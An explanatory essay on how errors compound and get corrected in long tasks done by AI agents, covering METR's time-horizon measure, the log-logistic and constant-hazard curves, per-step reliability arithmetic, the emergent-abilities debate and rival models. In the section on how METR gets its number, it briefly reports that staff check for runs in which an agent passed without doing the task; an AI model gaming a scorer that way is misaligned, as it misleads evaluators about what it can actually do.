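# Error compounding and self-correction in long tasks done by AI agents

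## What a time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, which let it take an action, look at the result and choose the next action. If each action in a task carries some chance of a mistake and the mistakes stay in the work, the chance of a correct result shrinks as the task gets longer. This is called error compounding. Agents also find and fix some of their mistakes, which is called self-correction. The balance between the two limits how long a task an agent can finish. The best-known measure of that limit is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its version in 2025.

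*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes among its examples a METR test in which the agent does a programming job that takes a skilled person about eight hours. The agent gets a Python tool for backtesting, which means replaying trades against past market data. It must make the tool about 30 times faster by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics chip. Everything the tool did before must still work.

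An agent could make many mistakes in a day of such work. It could misread the order in which the old program applies fees and fills orders, and then build every kernel on that misreading. It could write a kernel in which two threads update the same number at once, so that the totals are right on some runs and wrong on others. It could compare old and new results on a sample too small to include the case that fails. It could also stop after reaching a twelvefold speed-up. If a kernel crashes, the agent gets an error message and may fix the problem at once, but a wrong total that no test catches stays in the program until the scoring.

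Kwa and colleagues examined 63 failed runs on their own tasks. GPT-4 1106, a model from late 2023, kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures. The later OpenAI model o1 did this in only 2 of its 32 failures. It gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Because o1 solved more tasks, its failures were on harder ones, so these counts aren't error rates.

### How METR gets the number

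The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single actions that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 were software tasks from a collection named HCAST that take a person between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more.

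METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. Timing the first suite took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. Some tasks lack valid timings because too few people succeeded or nobody tried. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks.

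Each agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. A scoring program marks every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the agent passed without doing the task.

What remains is a table of successes and failures, with a human time beside each task. METR fits a logistic regression to it, in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the base-2 logarithm of human time rises: one fixed drop in the log-odds for every doubling of the task's length. Rearranged, the fitted curve is

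S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time of a task and S(t) the probability that the agent completes it. Statisticians know this shape as the log-logistic. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because at t = h the fraction is one half whatever β may be. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls around that point. With a very large β the agent would do nearly everything shorter than h and nearly nothing longer; with a small one, success tails off slowly in both directions. (If b is the drop in log-odds per doubling, then β = b/ln 2.)

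The 80% horizon can be read from the same curve. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = h/4^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which puts β between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's later figures as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a steeper curve, with β near 1.4. The predicted success rate is then 96% on five-minute tasks, 26% on two-hour tasks and 5% on a task as long as the backtesting job.

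The slope is the less reliable of the two parameters. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original fit, which gives each agent its own slope, with a fit that uses one slope for all agents. The single-slope fit predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between agents is noise.

### Human time is not running time

Every t in the formula is an amount of human working time, not the time an agent spends on the task or the number of actions it takes. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in a single step what a programmer would build up by trial and error. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore never have spent two hours on a task.

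The figure also depends on which tasks METR uses and which people it times, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) points out. The hired professionals start each task with no prior familiarity with it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real coding issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held for the backtesting job, someone who knew the program well might need 30 to 90 minutes.

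METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a single 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

### Steps, hazard and survival

In the theory of compounding errors, a step is a unit of work that an agent can get right or wrong within a task, such as reading a function, writing one kernel or choosing a test. Per-step reliability, p, is the chance that the agent does a step correctly, and the error rate is q = 1 − p. Two other terms come from survival analysis. The survival function is the chance that a run has not yet failed after n steps, and the hazard is the chance that it fails at the next step, given no failure so far.

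Suppose 1,000 runs start on a task in which any error is fatal and each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9. At the first step 100 runs fail and 900 go on. At the second step 90 fail, which is again a tenth of the remaining runs, so the hazard stays constant at 10%. After six steps 531 runs are left, and after seven 478, which is less than half of the original 1,000. The step horizon, which is the time horizon's counterpart in steps, therefore lies between six and seven.

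Now suppose the hazard halves to 5% from the third step on, perhaps because the hard decisions come early. After two steps, 810 of the thousand runs still survive, as before, but the number of failures doesn't pass half until the twelfth step. The two agents' step horizons differ by a factor of almost two, even though their hazards are the same for the first two steps.

Converting a step horizon into a time horizon requires a figure for how much human time a step represents. At three minutes per step, the first agent's six and a half steps come to about 20 minutes, but the three minutes is an assumption that METR's data don't establish. *The Ineliminable Anchor* similarly requires that, before any inference from a horizon to p, the horizon be calibrated to the units in which a particular task goes right or wrong.

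METR scores the finished work, so an error that the agent notices and fixes along the way doesn't lower its score, and the measured horizon already includes the effect of any self-correction. An agent that errs on one step in ten but immediately fixes nine out of ten errors would succeed about as often, and so have about the same horizon, as an agent that errs on one step in a hundred and never fixes any. A failure rate calculated from METR's success rates is therefore a rate of uncorrected errors, which can be far below the rate at which errors occur.

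### Length mixed with difficulty

A survival function follows runs through a task, whereas METR's success curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. The data behind the curve record whether each run succeeded, but not where it went wrong. Reading S(t) as a survival function requires assuming that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as the same work would be as a separate one-hour task. Much of the dispute about the mathematics depends on whether this prefix assumption holds.

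Tasks that take people the same amount of time are not equally hard for an AI. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result on only about one task in 32, but METR saw this on about two in three. Whether GPT-5 finished a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on which task it was.

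An agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer even if its errors don't compound. An agent that never slips would still fail tasks that demand a skill it lacks. If tasks that take humans longer more often demand such a skill, the agent's success rate will fall with human time, and a logistic curve may fit the results well. The GPT-5 results lie somewhere between this case and the coin flips.

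Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating the two and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for the AIs. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Human time alone can't account for how hard a task is for AI. Ord (2025), who proposed a constant-hazard model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that some simple spatial puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks would take people extremely long and AI very little time.

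### Horizons now

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours on Time Horizon 1.1, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the number literally because the best agents had come close to exhausting the task suite, it held few very long tasks, and the human times for those were often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

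Shorter horizons have wide margins too. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-4 1106 fell by 57%. A research note from METR (2026) suggests that errors in the human task times inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting them might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR hired were systematically fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in all of these variations.

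METR has since built a suite with much longer tasks, presented on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest figure comes from that suite and is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates, so a week is better taken as an order of magnitude.

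It is also a week of work that a program can check. The new suite includes some tasks that call for judgment, and agents did worse on them. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real-world tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI; extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. The extrapolation is rough, but errors in the human times alone could hardly explain a gap that large.

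## How small gains per step become large gains on long tasks

In the simplest model of error compounding, a task is a chain of n necessary steps, and the agent does each one correctly with the same probability p. Errors are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. The agent never corrects an error, so a single one fails the whole task. The chance of success is therefore p^n.

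On a task of 100 steps, an agent with a per-step success probability of p = 0.95 succeeds 0.6% of the time. An agent with p = 0.99 succeeds 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time. These agents would look much alike on a short test. On 20 separate steps, the first would make one mistake on average, and the other two would most likely make none.

The same expression gives the step horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive it by setting p^H equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms of both sides:

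H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, ln(s) is −0.693. When the error rate q is small, ln(p) is very close to −q, so H is about 0.69/q. An agent with p = 0.99 has a step horizon of 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has a horizon of 693. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, an agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 1.4 million.

### Shrinking gains and steady doublings

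Since the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, it doubles whenever the error rate halves. Each halving adds less to p than the one before:

| Per-step reliability | Gain in percentage points | Step horizon at 50% | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | – | 8 | 0.02% |
| 96% | 4 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 98% | 2 | 34 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 | 78% |
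| 99.875% | 0.125 | 554 | 88% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99.75% to 99.875% doubles the horizon, just as raising it from 92% to 96% does, but few benchmarks could detect the smaller gain. Sinha and colleagues also work out how reliable an agent must be for its horizon to keep doubling. If the horizon starts at one step, per-step accuracy p must equal 2^(−1/2^t) after t doublings, which gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and so on toward 100%, in ever smaller increments. Slowing gains on short benchmarks are therefore compatible with exponential growth in the horizon.

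The same gain in per-step accuracy adds more steps to the horizon when the agent is already more accurate. Raising p by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step at p = 90%, about eight steps at 99%, and about 350 steps at 99.8%. The slope of the horizon plotted against p is roughly 0.69/q², where q is the per-step error rate, so it quadruples whenever the error rate halves.

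*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which proposes breaking tasks into the smallest possible steps, suggests that small improvements on subtasks could bring exponential improvements in task length. As a function of the per-step success rate p, though, the horizon grows hyperbolically, as 1/q, where q is the error rate. It grows exponentially over time only if the error rate falls by the same proportion in every period. If the error rate instead fell by the same amount each period, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.8%, the horizon would become infinite after ten periods. If it fell toward a floor of 0.1%, the horizon would level off at 693 steps. The formula does not determine which of these will happen. It shows that flattening scores on short tests are not an argument against continued exponential growth, but it gives no reason to expect that growth.

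### How fast success rises on one task

Sinha and colleagues describe the growth in the horizon as sharp once per-step accuracy, p, passes 80%. The rise in the success rate on a single task also looks sharp when plotted against p. On a 100-step task, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% as p goes from 97.7% to 99.9%. On a 10,000-step task, the same rise happens between 99.977% and 99.999%.

The rise in success is less dramatic when measured against the error rate q. The chance of success, p^n, is 10% when q is about 2.3/n and 90% when q is about 0.105/n. For any large n, the error rate therefore has to fall about 22-fold, or about 4.5 halvings, to raise success from 10% to 90%. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, success on a longer task starts to climb later, but the climb takes just as long.

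METR's log-logistic curve usually gives a slower rise. On this curve, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon. Going from 10% to 90% success raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so h has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/β).

Turning doublings into months takes two assumptions: that each step stands for a fixed amount of human time, so that halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, and that horizons go on doubling at a steady pace. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and at 4.3 months from 2023 on. The rise from 10% to 90% then takes:

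| Success curve | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months, at 7 per doubling | Months, at 4.3 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p^n | 22-fold | 4.5 | 31 | 19 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1.4 | 23-fold | 4.5 | 32 | 19 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 81-fold | 6.3 | 44 | 27 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 243-fold | 7.9 | 55 | 34 |

So a family of agents would need roughly 1.5 to 4.5 years to go from occasional to dependable success on a fixed task. That is quick, but someone who repeated the test every few months would see gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

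The curves differ more at low success rates, which matters for any capability that depends on one long unbroken chain of work. Suppose a research project would take a person ten weeks and cannot be split up because its steps are so closely connected. For an agent with a horizon of one working week, roughly the newest estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the project is ten horizons long. Under p^n, the agent's chance of finishing it is (1/2)^10, or 0.1%. Under the log-logistic curve with β = 1, the chance is 1 in 11, or 9%. Thirty trial runs would probably yield no successes in the first case and two or three in the second.

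Both curves put the chance at 50% once the horizon reaches ten weeks. That is 3.3 doublings away, which would take 23 months at the slower pace and 14 at the faster. Under p^n, the chance stays below 10% until about 12 months before that point, or seven to eight months at the faster pace. An evaluator who ran only the full project would therefore rarely see a success during the first half of that period. Testing on shorter tasks would give earlier warning, provided that the long project is a chain of similar steps.

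If people can divide the project, they need far fewer runs. Suppose they split it into ten one-week parts, check each part and rerun the ones that failed. At a 50% chance of success per part, they would need about 20 runs in total, whereas the undivided project would take about 1,000 attempts for each success. This assumes that someone can recognize a failed part and that reruns are independent. GPT-5 often failed every attempt at the same METR task, which suggests that reruns are frequently not independent.

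### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers had already argued over curves like these when debating emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

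They explain this with p^n, treating each token as a step. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model produces text. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and successively larger models get each token right with probability 30%, 60% and 90%. If only a perfect answer counts, their success rates are 0.2%, 8% and 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 3.5 to 2 to 0.5. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably get none right, so it would appear unable to do the task even though it can occasionally succeed.

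Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 family models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, the ability to give longer answers seemed to appear abruptly. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^n predicts.

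"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined earlier claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading, both of which give a model full marks or none. The researchers also deliberately produced the appearance of emergence in an image classifier. Its accuracy on single images improved smoothly, but it seemed to gain an ability suddenly when a set of images counted as correct only if the classifier got every image right.

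Part of the suddenness comes from gaps between models. The GPT-3 family had four sizes available to the public, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A rise that would have spanned several intermediate models can look like one jump on a plot.

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts this analysis but denies that it makes emergence an illusion. He compares a model to an athlete in training, whose jump height grows smoothly while the chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle rises sharply at some point. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that involve reasoning, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Barak adds that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. They might forecast a future model's average error quite precisely and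 still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this reply. They don't rule out genuine emergence, and they grant that the best metric may depend on what people want from the model. I think both positions can be right, because one is about forecasting and the other is about use. A graded score is better for forecasting, but a trader has little use for a backtesting tool that gets its totals wrong, even if most of its lines are correct.

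The time horizon partly serves both. METR scores each task as either a success or a failure, but its tasks vary widely in length. As agents improve, they go from rarely solving to usually solving progressively longer tasks, so the horizon rises steadily.

### LeCun's case against autoregressive models

LeCun (2023) drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same formula in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, basing each on the tokens before it. LeCun assumed that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Because this probability shrinks exponentially with length, LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun's proposed redesign was a system that plans its answer, using a learned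 model of the world to search for the actions that best meet its objectives.

The forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* includes a summary of LeCun's argument by a commenter named Razied, who applied the argument to the pace of progress. Razied wrote that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat", yet it "merely doubles" the length of text that a model can keep coherent. Sinha and colleagues adopt LeCun's assumptions for their formula but reach the opposite conclusion, that small gains in p produce very large gains on long tasks. Both sides agree that halving the error rate doubles the length, but they disagree about how hard it is to halve the error rate.

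The evidence so far supports Sinha and colleagues on that point. METR's current estimates of models' time horizons rise from 3.6 minutes for GPT-4 1106 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 59-fold increase in less than two years. If the chain model is right and each step corresponds to a fixed amount of human time, developers halved the rate of uncorrected errors nearly six times in that period.

Making models bigger can't account for all of the gain. In the model that Schaeffer and colleagues use, −ln(p) is the loss per token, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts text, and it falls as a power of the number of parameters. With an illustrative exponent of 0.1, halving the loss once takes about 1,000 times as many parameters, and halving it six times takes about 10^18 times as many. If agents' steps improved only as fast as token prediction does in that model, Razied's "merely"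 would be fair. Most of the gain must have come from other sources, which could include better training, better tools and agents that fix more of their own mistakes.

LeCun also makes the outlook worse than necessary by counting errors per token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that a 1% error rate per token gives a 50% chance of a correct answer at about 70 tokens, and a 0.1% rate gives the same chance at about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text. Miranda, a co-author of Schaeffer's, accepts the algebra but doubts that errors in real systems occur at a constant rate, are independent and cannot be undone.

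Many tokens may also matter very little. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and argues that the important errors fall on a small set of key tokens. At a 1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance of being right if every token matters, and a 40% chance if only 90 do. The chance still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly, unless key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts.

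The assumption that errors are independent is less secure. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and the slide in a New York University seminar covered by PPC Land stated the assumption explicitly. Errors can be dependent because a model may err more often after seeing its own mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues found in experiments, or because it may notice a mistake and repair it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law. In the studies it reviews, agents' runs tended either to go well or to derail badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict what causes a run to derail.

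The optimistic case depends most on the premise that every step is equally reliable. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a model which is consistently wrong on even one step has practically no chance of completing the chain, however good it is at the rest. Taking a majority vote over several attempts doesn't help, because most of them make the same mistake. Suppose an agent does 99 steps of a 100-step task with 99.9% reliability and the remaining one with 20%. Its average reliability is 99.1%, so p^n predicts a 41% success rate. The actual rate is 18%, and making the other 99 steps perfect would raise it only to 20%.

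## The constant-hazard model and its rivals

The formula p^n needs a count of steps, and METR's data don't contain one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, got round this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by using human time instead. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If this hazard is λ per minute, the agent completes a task of t minutes with probability

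S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h = ln(2)/λ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. It is a half-life in human working time, however long the agent itself takes.

### Premises and predictions

Like p^n, the constant-hazard model assumes that the agent must succeed at every subtask, that failures are independent, and that a failed subtask stays failed. But it assumes that the risk of failure in a subtask depends only on how long the subtask would take a person, instead of being equal at every step.

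Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter how the task is divided. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty one-minute tasks. If S(t) is the probability of completing a task of length t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b), and the exponential is the only steadily declining curve with this property. The model doesn't require an estimate of minutes per step, but it assumes that equal stretches of human time carry equal risk, whatever the work is.

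A constant hazard also means that progress so far has no effect on the risk ahead. An agent with a half-life of four hours has a 50% chance of getting halfway through METR's eight-hour backtesting job. If it gets there, it has a 50% chance of finishing, so its overall chance is 25%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task simply by doing a day's work twice.

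The half-life also fixes the horizon at every other success rate. Setting S(t) equal to a required rate s gives t = h × log₂(1/s):

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Months until it reaches the same length, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 (about 1/3) | 11 |
| 90% | 0.15 (about 1/7) | 19 |
| 99% | 0.014 (about 1/70) | 43 |

An agent with a one-hour half-life would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

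### How well the curve fits

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. The exponential curves fitted better than METR's log-logistic curves for some agents and worse for others, and about as well overall. Ord preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two. He compared the fits by eye and asked for a formal comparison.

METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.32. METR's later estimates of 55 and 20 minutes give 0.36. The ratio is a weak test of the model because it depends heavily on the choice of fitted curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit lower the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35% and raise their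 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The exponential also fits a different set of tasks fairly well. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website where people solve mathematical puzzles by writing programs. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solution times. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, forcing it through 100% at zero length. Across 22 AI configurations, the line accounted for a median of 92% of the variation between groups, ranging from 99% for GPT-5.4 to 47% for GPT-5.1. Holmes and Schmitt have no clear explanation for the poor fits. They had to leave out any group in which an AI solved nothing, since zero has no logarithm, so the fits provide little evidence about the longest tasks.

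Human success rates departed from the constant-hazard curve more clearly than agents' did. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would predict a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting subtasks that went wrong earlier.

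Another explanation is that the human curve combines people of different ability. Suppose half of them have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of ten hours. Together they succeed on 51% of 1.5-hour tasks and 22% of 12-hour tasks, much as METR observed, even though each person's hazard is constant. Almost all the successes at 12 hours come from the stronger half.

Ord notes in a footnote that the same thing can happen with tasks. If some tasks carry more risk per minute than others, an agent's success curve is an average of several exponentials. It falls more slowly than any single exponential would, and the hazard appears to decline even if it is constant within every task. This averaging can produce METR's curve. If the hazard rate λ varies across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average of e^(−λt) is exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is the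 log-logistic with β = 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that some mixture of constant hazards gives the log-logistic for any β up to 1.

Ord argued that the data didn't yet justify anything more complicated than a constant hazard, without claiming that the hazard was precisely constant, and left open whether the model would hold for other tasks. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), that the rate probably does fall during a task. Hamilton (2026) had already fitted curves that suggest a falling rate, though averaging over tasks could also produce such curves.

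### From fit to cause

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

The inference about recovery is the weaker of the two. An agent that makes frequent errors but repairs a fixed share of them still has a constant hazard, though a lower one than if it repaired none. Recovery would cause a departure from the constant-hazard curve only if that share changed with the length of the task.

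The Project Euler results weaken the inference about subtasks. Holmes and Schmitt point out that solving a typical problem there depends on finding one mathematical insight, after which there is little left to get wrong. If the exponential fits such problems well, a good fit elsewhere doesn't show that agents had many chances to make a mistake. At least two other mechanisms produce a similar or identical curve.

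### The hardest part of the task

A longer task has more subtasks and is more likely to contain a particularly hard one. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models only the second effect, treating a task as being as hard as its hardest subtask. In the backtesting job, the hardest subtask might be the one kernel in which thousands of threads add to the same total. An agent that can write that kernel can presumably write the others.

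The Bradley–Terry model is a standard way to rate chess players and other competitors. Each has a strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Hilton treats a task as a contest between the agent and the task. The agent draws n_M random numbers, the task draws n_T from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if the highest number is one of its own. Since each number is equally likely to be the highest, the agent's chance is n_M/(n_M + n_T). If n_T is proportional to human time, this becomes

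S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

which is METR's curve with the slope β fixed at 1. Like Ord's model, it has only one free parameter.

Hilton checked the prediction with METR's code. For 14 language models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted slopes ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and averaged 0.86. Hilton attributes the shortfall to noise in the human times, which flattens the fitted curve. An exponential has a slope of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 on the same scale, so a constant hazard needs more flattening to match these figures, whether from noise or from differences between tasks.

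The two models give similar answers up to the 50% horizon and quite different ones beyond it:

| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant hazard | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 84% | 80% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 11% |

Only tasks several times longer than an agent's horizon can separate the curves well, and METR has few of those for the best agents.

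Hilton considers both models imperfect because a constant hazard leaves out agents' recovery from small errors, and the Bradley–Terry model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Replying to the post, Ord called the constant-hazard model "something of a null hypothesis for other approaches to beat" and expected that one eventually would. Ord also found it odd to compare only the highest numbers, and thought it more natural for the agent to have to pass a series of subtasks, each with its own chance of success, but wasn't sure what curve would result.

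If the subtasks' chances of success are independent draws from one distribution, average success still falls exponentially with the number of subtasks. The average success rate on tasks with n subtasks is the average chance per subtask raised to the power n. Mixing easy and hard subtasks therefore doesn't by itself change the curve's exponential shape. The shape changes only if something makes a whole task or a whole run easier or harder. In Hilton's model, the agent's highest number does this, because the agent has to get past every subtask with it, so a poor draw weakens the agent throughout the run.

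### Missing know-how

Success can also fall exponentially with task length when the agent makes no random slips. Suppose that each task draws its subtasks at random from a large pool, and that the agent always succeeds at 98% of the pool and always fails at the rest. A task with 34 subtasks then has about a 50% chance of containing only subtasks the agent can do, and a task with 68 has about a 25% chance. The success curve is exactly Ord's, but the hazard is now the share of the pool that the agent hasn't learned. Human time matters only because it roughly tracks how many different subtasks a task requires.

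On this account, an agent that doesn't know how to stop two threads from overwriting each other's totals will fail the backtesting job on every attempt. An agent will do better than you would expect from the job's length if most of the eight hours are spent repeating something it knows how to do. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, an hour of repetition is as risky as an hour of new work.

The accounts also differ about progress. If horizons grow because agents learn more of the pool, then growth depends on training data and practice in each field, and gains in programming may not carry over to medicine or robotics. METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. This is consistent with that account, but METR attributes the gap partly to poor perception, which could equally mean a higher chance of error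 on every step.

Any account that measures tasks by human time has trouble explaining some evidence. METR cites an OpenAI result on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark in which every task has a price. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, but it didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded, and METR doesn't know why. The know-how account also has trouble explaining why agents do better when they spend longer reasoning, unless many subtasks are at the edge of what they can do.

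METR's interpretation in 2025 was closer to Ord's. When it announced the time-horizon results, METR wrote that agents seem to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lack the skills for single steps.

### Adding up surprisals

Cozmin Ududec of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a more flexible model to explain three puzzles in METR's results. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, drops the assumption that steps are independent. Let P_i be the chance that an agent does step i well enough, given that it did all the earlier steps well enough. The chance of success is then the product of all the P_i, whatever the dependence between steps, and it can be written as

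S = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n)), with s_i = −ln(P_i)

Here s_i is the surprisal of step i, which is zero for a step that the agent is certain to do and large for a step that it will probably fail. The formula so far is an identity, so it fits any data. It becomes a testable model if we assume that the sum grows as a power of task length, multiplied by one factor for the agent and another for the task. If the power is 1 and all tasks have the same factor, the result is Ord's model.

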